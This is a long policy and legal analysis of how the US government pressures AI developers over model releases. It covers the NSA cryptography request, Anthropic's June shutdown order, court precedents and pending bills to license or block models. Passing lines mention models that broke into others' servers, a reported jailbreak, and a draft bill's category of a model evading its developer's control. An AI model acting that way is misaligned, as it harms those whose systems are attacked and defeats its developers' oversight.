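By December 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online communication. That month the NSA asked both companies to pause this research or leave it to small, tightly defined teams that would coordinate with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

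The companies answered in an unusual joint statement on 5 December. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*, which concludes that the research appears to be continuing.

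The companies may have accepted the NSA's alternative, even though that sentence reads like a refusal. OpenAI told its researchers to stop work that could break encryption and concentrated that work in smaller groups, according to IRIB News' *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian state broadcaster's summary of American and British press reports. If that second-hand account is right, OpenAI gave the NSA much of what it wanted while publicly defending its own right to continue.

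The request also concerned research, not a model release. The companies had no launch date to miss and no customers waiting, so a pause would have hurt them less in the short run than a blocked flagship release. They also answered together, and the government would find it harder to punish both of its leading AI developers than to punish one and buy from the other, as the Pentagon did in the spring. A developer that refuses a request about its own release would usually do so alone.

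| Developer | What officials asked for | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | Take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within 90 minutes | Kept them online past the deadline | A binding order the same day |
| Meta, by 23 June | Join the testing agreements | Had not signed, but said it hoped to | No known penalty |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, December | Pause cryptography research or confine it to small teams | Announced restrictions but no pause | No known penalty, though only days have passed |

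Only Anthropic's refusal in June led to a sanction, and only that refusal kept a model online after officials had called it a national security threat. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the risk of refusing depends mostly on how alarmed officials are about a particular model, and much less on whether the developer takes part in the review. Conner's argument is convincing for a model that alarms the government, but much less so for ordinary releases.

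### Why a developer may want the review

Conner's argument also assumes that developers would stay out if they could. Some wanted government testing long before they could have feared the June directive. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, Altman said he was happy about it, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he was looking forward to the first test, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The year before, Anthropic had asked for an extra $15 million for the institute's parent agency, which a company hoping to avoid testing would be unlikely to do.

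One possible loss is access to government knowledge that a developer can't easily get elsewhere. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reports that Anthropic worked for a year with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that blocks conversations that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A private company could hardly test such a tool well on its own, because much of what the tool has to recognise is secret.

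Review may also protect a developer from blame. Microsoft said its testing partnership with CAISI was needed to build trust and confidence in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. If a reviewed model later helps someone attack a hospital, its developer can say government experts had examined it too. This protection is political, not legal, because the review gives no clearance and a state attorney general could sue anyway. It may still matter a lot to a company whose models have recently broken into other people's servers.

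Finally, developers may want rules that bind their rivals. In 2024 Altman stressed that testing should happen at the national level, while California was considering its own AI safety bill. Khaleej Times reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists a central role in the new tests. A developer with one reviewer and a known procedure would not have to satisfy several offices at once.

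Uniform rules would also reduce the harm from a 13-day delay. Much of that harm comes from customers who leave for a competitor, and fewer would leave if every competitor had to wait as long. But a developer can want a review and still object when officials use it to limit a release, as OpenAI did in June. The August framework does little to delay competitors, since any developer may decline to join and Meta can publish the weights of its open models without going through it.

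## Could a developer challenge the government in court?

A developer could refuse a request with less fear if it expected a court to block any punishment within days. Its chances in court depend on what it challenges. Congress has exempted export-control letters, which are formal orders, from most judicial review. Informal requests aren't exempt, but they may contain nothing for a judge to strike down. No developer is known to have sued over either. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain-risk label in two courts, but it obeyed the June directive without suing.

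### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court's leading case on informal censorship is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also gave the lists to the police, and an officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. Four paperback publishers sued, and the Court found the scheme unconstitutional. The distributor could legally have ignored the notices, but the Court did not regard his compliance as voluntary, because people do not lightly disregard a thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

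The Court returned to the problem in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also told the insurer Lloyd's she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not coerce it in order to suppress someone's speech. The Court considered four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion, none of them decisive alone. The table applies them to the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6.

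| Factor | Suggests coercion | Suggests persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Altman told staff that officials were approving customers one by one | No reported ultimatum, and Altman called the talks productive |
| Power over the company | Lutnick, whose department controls exports, spoke to Altman two days before the preview | The two White House offices that made the request do not regulate OpenAI |
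| Whether the company felt threatened | OpenAI complied despite its objections, two weeks after Fable went offline | OpenAI said it wanted to help design a process for later releases |
| Mention of consequences | One unsourced report that Lutnick warned Altman | No official is known to have named a penalty |

On the public evidence, OpenAI's case would be weaker than either the publishers' or the NRA's. A later developer might have a stronger case because it could cite the export-control chief's July remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools". Legal commentary on Mondaq also suggests that the risk of national security scrutiny may make the voluntary review close to mandatory in practice. But the government could answer that cooperation is routine. Forlini (2026) reports that Google also gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model in July.

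The 90-minute ultimatum to Anthropic looks much more like a threat. But Anthropic let it expire, so its losses came from the formal order that followed.

Both Supreme Court cases also involved speech. A developer relying on them would have to show that holding back a model suppresses speech, or that officials were punishing the company for its views.

### Who was injured, and by whom?

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) on this requirement. Two states and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. Lower courts restricted officials' contacts with the platforms, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. The platforms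 had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts took place. The plaintiffs also wanted an injunction, a court order against future conduct, so they had to show that officials would probably cause them more harm soon.

OpenAI would start from a stronger position because officials approached it directly. But it had publicly said it was phasing the release partly for safety reasons, and it still had two weeks of testing left. The government would use both facts to argue that OpenAI caused its own delay. By July the delay was over, and OpenAI would have needed evidence that officials were about to do the same thing again.

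A developer would also have little chance of recovering lost revenue. The Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to sue federal agencies, does not provide damages. The NRA sued Vullo, a former New York regulator, under a statute that covers state officials, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow similar damages claims against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation. Even after the NRA won at the Supreme Court, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

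A customer that officials kept off the GPT-5.6 list might have a better claim than OpenAI. The customer would resemble the publishers in *Bantam Books*, who won even though officials had pressured their distributor rather than them. It would still have to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had excluded it. Altman's memo would help prove this, but a company that OpenAI never proposed would have no case.

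### Why a request may be unreviewable

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. Unless another statute allows review, the company must identify a "final agency action", meaning one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A request that a company may lawfully ignore seems to have no legal consequences.

A threat does not necessarily change this. The Food and Drug Administration sent warning letters to makers of ear candles, telling them they were selling unapproved medical devices and could face enforcement. The makers sued, but in 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the letters were not final, because the agency had not finished deciding and the letters bound nobody.

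Courts sometimes review an informal document if the agency treats it as binding. A developer could try to argue that officials treat the August framework this way, but would need evidence of how they apply it and a copy of the text, which even the participating companies apparently lack. In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues more generally that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify.

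### What remains against an export-control letter

The June directive had obvious legal consequences, so it would meet the finality requirement. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review, apart from some penalty cases. A judge therefore could not ask the usual questions, such as whether the Commerce Department had considered the evidence or acted arbitrarily.

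A company could still argue that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, for example because using a model is not an export. Courts rarely accept such claims, which the Supreme Court compared in 2025 to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The company would normally have to show that the department violated a clear and specific prohibition, and the law on remote access to models is unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, but unprecedented breadth alone would not meet this test.

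Constitutional claims also remain available, because courts assume that Congress leaves them open unless it clearly says otherwise. A developer could claim a violation of due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes someone's property. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell four wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The law on foreign investment bars courts from reviewing such an order, but the appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls its unclassified evidence and let the company respond. Anthropic might have made a similar claim, since a source close to it said officials gave no details of the jailbreak in their first call. But Ralls won only a fairer procedure and did not get its wind farms back, and the government can argue that in an emergency it may hold the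 hearing afterwards.

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned in June against assuming that courts would reject the government's defence, because judges give the government leeway on national security. It noted that some lawyers had predicted in March that the supply-chain-risk label would not survive its first legal challenge. Three months after the June warning, an appeals court upheld one of the two designations.

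### Encryption code and the Bernstein case

The closest precedent for a free-speech challenge comes from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal district court ruled that human-readable source code is speech. In December 1996 it held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until officials give permission.

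An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. By then the Commerce Department had taken over encryption controls, so the panel was judging an earlier version of the regulations that Lutnick used in June 2026. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no meaningful check by the courts. The panel stressed that it was not saying that all software is speech. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Courts may therefore find the panel's reasoning in Bernstein's case persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

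### Are weights and outputs speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, try to apply this history to AI models. Both belong to AI safety organisations and want restrictions that would survive in court, so they have a reason to test the objections carefully, though also a reason to hope that the objections fail. They distinguish three parts of a model:

- Training algorithms are probably protected. Engineers write them as readable text and discuss them with one another, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle.
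- Weights are probably not protected. They instruct a machine, and nobody conveys an idea to another person through trillions of numbers.
- Outputs are probably protected when a person uses a model to say something, but the model has no speech rights of its own.

They acknowledge a weakness in their argument about weights. Most software does something other than produce language, so a court can separate what it does from what it expresses. But a language model's function is to produce expression, so a critic could say the two cannot be separated.

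Outputs matter more than weights in a case like Fable's, because customers lost access to the model's answers. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has pointed out that the Supreme Court protects even foreign propaganda for the sake of the people who want to read it. That reasoning could protect a model's answers without giving the model any rights. But Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI outputs are protected speech.

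Winning this argument would not be enough. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite several such cases, including the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software. Officials could describe the June directive as a restriction on breaking into computers.

### Would a release licence be a prior restraint?

To forbid a publication outright, which is one kind of prior restraint, the government must show that the publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1971 it failed to meet this standard when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

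A licensing system is easier to defend if it has safeguards. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that officials justify a refusal. They expect that a system for approving models could meet these conditions. The safeguards might not be necessary if a court found that the rules did not depend on the content of speech.

The June directive would do badly on this test. Lutnick set no end date, the regulation he cited makes refusing a licence the default, and nobody published a standard for judging whether a model is safe. If a court treated access to Fable as protected speech, a carefully written licensing law would be easier to defend than the directive.

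A developer could avoid the dispute about models and speech by arguing that officials had punished it for what it said. Anthropic did this in its case against the Pentagon. The judge called the ban on its products "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A litigation update from the legal publisher Chambers concludes that other contractors may be able to use the same claim, although higher courts could still narrow it. An AI company that publicly criticised the review and then received an export-control letter could start to build such a case, but it would need evidence of motive, and in June officials could cite a reported jailbreak as a reason for acting.

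Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the lack of clear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies itself endangers protected expression. A company can be careful about what it says without ever being sanctioned, and then it has nothing to challenge in court.

### A mandatory licence without Congress

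A president who ordered developers to obtain a licence without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. An agency needs that authority to act, and Just Security argues that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system without a plausible statutory basis. It adds that even a sympathetic Supreme Court would not want to approve new regulation of so large an industry without one. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion through the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court enforced such limits against Trump in February 2026, when it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not let him impose tariffs.

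The June order avoids this problem by asking for cooperation. Section 3 disclaims mandatory licensing, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulation would have to come from Congress. A developer would therefore gain nothing by arguing that the president cannot require a licence, because the government would agree.

A voluntary review combined with a binding export power is harder to challenge in court than a licence would be. A developer would have to persuade the court to treat the two as one system, which is roughly how critics see them. Proving this would take evidence that officials use the export power to enforce the review, though a single written threat might be enough.

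### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company, brought the only known challenge to the June directive. It filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the shutdown, and asked the court to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the model was integral to building and running its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It therefore had a concrete injury from the shutdown, which Anthropic had publicly blamed on the directive.

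Legion argued that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers under the export statute. It also argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which the president may not restrict under a separate law on economic emergencies. Harvard Law Review considers that description arguable but points out that the export rules contain no equivalent limit. Lutnick had relied on the export rules, so the second argument would have mattered more if the government had used sanctions.

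The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that the case was never only about Legion and that every company building on American AI faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). She was speaking for her client, but the suit ended without an answer to the question she raised.

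A lawsuit can sometimes continue after the government lifts the order being challenged. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the government's No Fly List after officials had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Anthropic could make this argument more strongly than Legion, since Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But Anthropic has promised to cooperate with the department on future models, and the office it would be suing also decides whether it has kept that promise.

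### Protect Democracy's suit for the rules

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit seeking the text of the August framework, requested records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them in federal court in Washington on 1 September. The agencies are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy wants to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it.

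In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to make the agencies process the requests quickly. According to its complaint, developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so several more would go through the review before an ordinary lawsuit ended. The group proposed 30 September as the deadline for the records.

The answer came on 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They did have to supply an index, which reveals more than officials had said in public:

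| Record | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 pages |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 pages |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners were cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages |

The 28 messages are the best documentary evidence so far that the government approved developers' early customers. The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's preview opened, and the messages continued after the August framework was complete. The agencies say the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This fits Altman's account, in which OpenAI proposed customers and officials cleared them. At least for the choice of early customers, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's July statement that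 no permission was required or granted. The index does not show whether officials rejected anyone.

The government's reasons for secrecy are open to challenge. It relies partly on an exemption for classified national security information, although a White House official had already acknowledged that the framework was not classified. It also cites confidential business information, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and no later ruling is known.

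Even a plaintiff who won completely would get only documents. These could still help a later plaintiff, who might learn from the framework or the emails whether officials treat approval as a condition of release.

### Why slow remedies add to the pressure

Courts can rule quickly when the government has issued a written order. The table shows how long several plaintiffs waited for a ruling in their favour.

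| Plaintiff | Counted from | Ruling | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, one of the law firms that Trump targeted | Executive order, 6 March 2025 | Temporary restraining order, 12 March 2025 | 6 days |
| Anthropic | First supply-chain-risk announcement, 27 February 2026 | Preliminary injunction, 26 March 2026 | 27 days |
| Ralls | Order to sell, September 2012 | Appeals court ruling, July 2014 | About 22 months |
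| Bernstein | Lawsuit, February 1995 | Ruling against the licensing system, December 1996 | About 22 months |

Relief within six days, which Perkins Coie got, would have been quick enough to help OpenAI or Anthropic in June. But the firm was challenging open punishment, and the judge did not have to decide whether code is speech or a model is an export. Anthropic waited 27 days, longer than either the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 or Fable's 18-day shutdown, and did not win a final ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California until August. That court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim", so the delay was not due to strong evidence on the government's side.

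A request that lasts two or three weeks will usually end before a judge rules on it. Suing also turns a private negotiation into a public fight with the officials who will review the developer's next model. OpenAI expected to launch in a couple of weeks, and a lawsuit could easily have made it wait longer.

Faster courts would help less than one might expect, because an injunction can restore access to a model but cannot bring back customers who left or investors who lost confidence. In the earlier example, refusing a request risks an 18-day shutdown and other losses worth 50 days of revenue, so a developer would accept a 13-day wait if it put the chance of a shutdown above 19%. If a court could reliably end the shutdown after seven days and the other losses stayed the same, that threshold would rise only to 13/57, or about 23%.

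Courts offer more protection against a long delay or an indefinite refusal than against a short delay. After six months of waiting, a developer would have a clearer injury, less to lose by suing, and time to obtain a preliminary ruling. A developer facing an export-control letter would still have to overcome the limits on judicial review.

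## What would a legal power to block releases look like?

Suing over a short hold is difficult partly because no statute defines when the government may hold back a model. Congress could pass one, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, subject advanced models to evaluation and let the government block dangerous ones. Any of them would give the US government a formal veto over releases, including those to Americans, which export law does not cover.

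| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| How the government stops a release | By withholding approval | By blocking a dangerous model | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
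| Status | Introduced on 3 December | Summary published on 19 November, with no bill text a week later | Discussion draft published on 2 December |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him, assuming every member voted.

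### Approval before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. However, OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 without asking anyone, and MONITOR would make such a launch illegal.

Under a licensing law, officials can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. A deadline and a rule for what happens when officials miss it therefore matter more in MONITOR than in a bill that requires them to issue an order to block a release. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a deadline, such a rule, an appeal or a fine in their comparison.

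OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it once a deadline passed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that this requirement would have force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI, with its small budget, fell behind, a licensing rule without a deadline would delay the models awaiting evaluation, while OpenAI's rule would let developers release them unexamined.

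OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring government testing before deployment, with daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies as well. Her framework, not yet a bill, would require an AI company to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

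### A regulator without binding standards

The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models without setting binding federal safety standards. More detail is available on the original version, which Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

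The July bill would place more requirements on larger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer would also need someone to certify that it follows its chosen safety framework. Only the very largest would have a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices are good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

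The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that such an order could also cover models a company uses only internally. That would matter in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved models OpenAI had not released.

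The word "imminent" would rule out some of what officials did in June. They asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate, which is not the same as believing a catastrophe was near. But without a federal standard for a safe model, the secretary would have to decide case by case what counts as a catastrophic risk, and a court might hesitate to second-guess that decision.

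Trahan's November revision mainly changes how the bill treats state laws. The July bill would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, while the revision would keep any state law that offers more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

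The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors promise civil penalties, "due process" and a targeted emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but they do not describe how a developer would appeal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

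Permanent evaluators could object months before a launch, whereas officials under the August framework reportedly prefer to see a model when it is almost ready. Government testing could also be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, because there are only about five frontier labs.

The bill would give the government power over much more than releases. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

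Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company that replaced its models as quickly as Anthropic replaced Fable 5 would go through six models before the standards applied. The secretary's emergency power, however, would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could therefore legally halt a model before most of the rules meant to guide that decision were in force. Developers would know little more about what might trigger the power than Anthropic did in June.

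### A switch for models already in use

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system. The bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, under rules due 90 days after the bill became law.

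The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model has earned nothing when it launches, so the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June, three days after its launch, unless the department counted it as part of an older system. The bill would therefore let the government recall established products but give it little direct say over new releases.

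Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day, so its developer could not afford to defy an emergency order for long. A system would have to earn more than $7.3 billion a year to cover the larger fine.

### Anthropic's plan: go to court first

Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, but its draft bill, which leaked in October, would make that power hard to use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.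 Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

The department would then have to petition a federal court for an order rather than issue one itself. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market.

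Hashim argues that this would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also criticises letting evaluators certify themselves without having to meet any federal standard. Developers could also pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

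Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a tougher outline on 30 November. It includes mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside companies and independent testing backed by a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. That is far longer than the 13-day hold on GPT-5.6, but it would restrict a company's own research and not necessarily delay sales.

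### Europe and China

The European Union has chosen to act after release. Under its AI Act, a developer does not need approval before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can then evaluate the model.

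Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, one day after the White House's deadline for its own framework. A European developer that receives a request can look up the possible fine for refusing, while OpenAI had to guess in June what would happen if it refused.

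China reviews some AI services before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but officials examine the model before they accept it, so in practice it works much like a licence. Political content is a central concern, since the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public, so they would not have applied to an internal accident like OpenAI's.

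Britain has no statutory power to block a release.

### Who wants a statute, and why

Some critics, such as the policy analyst Neil Chilson, mainly object to informality. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long criticized government gatekeeping. His book *Permissionless Innovation* argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. That is an argument against both MONITOR and private phone calls from the White House. Of the American proposals, Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting Thierer's standard, because the government would have to prove its case to a judge.

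Others think voluntary review is too weak. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that competition makes self-regulation hard to sustain because more careful companies can fall behind less careful ones. Meta gave some support to this concern when it released a model while still putting off a testing agreement. Oversight may also be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming more difficult to understand why the models act as they do.

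The administration prefers voluntary commitments, and Trump described the September accord as "morally binding". WLRN reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The administration's practical case is that an export-control letter can take effect the same day, while a petition to a court could take weeks. It also holds that a secret benchmark is harder to game, and that officials can change an informal arrangement as quickly as the models change.

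Speed and secrecy are good reasons for an emergency power and classified tests, but a statute can provide both, and neither reason justifies denying developers a deadline and an appeal. Flexibility is a better argument for informal review. A detailed law could be slow to take effect, as the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act shows, and a threshold that Congress set for cyberattacks might miss the next danger. A statute can leave such details to an agency, as the SAFE AI Act would, but the agency would then have much of the discretion that critics of the informal system want to limit.

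### More power, or limits on the power already in use?

The events of June 2026 illustrate how each proposal might work. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that Amazon's jailbreak created an imminent risk of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It would probably have failed on the public evidence, because Anthropic reported that weaker models could reproduce the same exploit, but officials may also have had secret evidence. Under MONITOR, Anthropic would have needed approval before launching Fable 5. It might have received approval, because weeks of joint testing had found no universal jailbreak. If so, the government would have had to explain why it was withdrawing a model it had approved.

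GPT-5.6 would have been different because officials had no finding of imminent harm. They probably could not have blocked it under Anthropic's draft or the July version of FRONTIER, but they could still have asked OpenAI to wait. Under MONITOR they would not have needed OpenAI's agreement, and without a deadline the wait could have lasted much longer than 13 days.

The main evidence that a statute would limit officials' existing power is how they have used it. They approved early customers in private letters and took two models offline without publishing a standard. A law that made them give reasons and meet a deadline would restrict both practices. CFIUS is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since its reviews have deadlines and presidents have rarely used their veto.

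A licensing law would reach releases that officials have little power over now, such as a model sold only to verified Americans. If it covered open-weight models, the government could block one before anyone downloaded it. The informal system is not known to have permanently stopped any model, so a power to refuse release would be new in practice as well as in law.

A statute might not end informal pressure either. An AI developer that needed a licence for every model would be in the same position as the drug companies Lars Noah described, which give in to informal requests because they will need approval again. The appeal might then help little, since a company would hesitate to challenge the regulator that would soon judge its next release.

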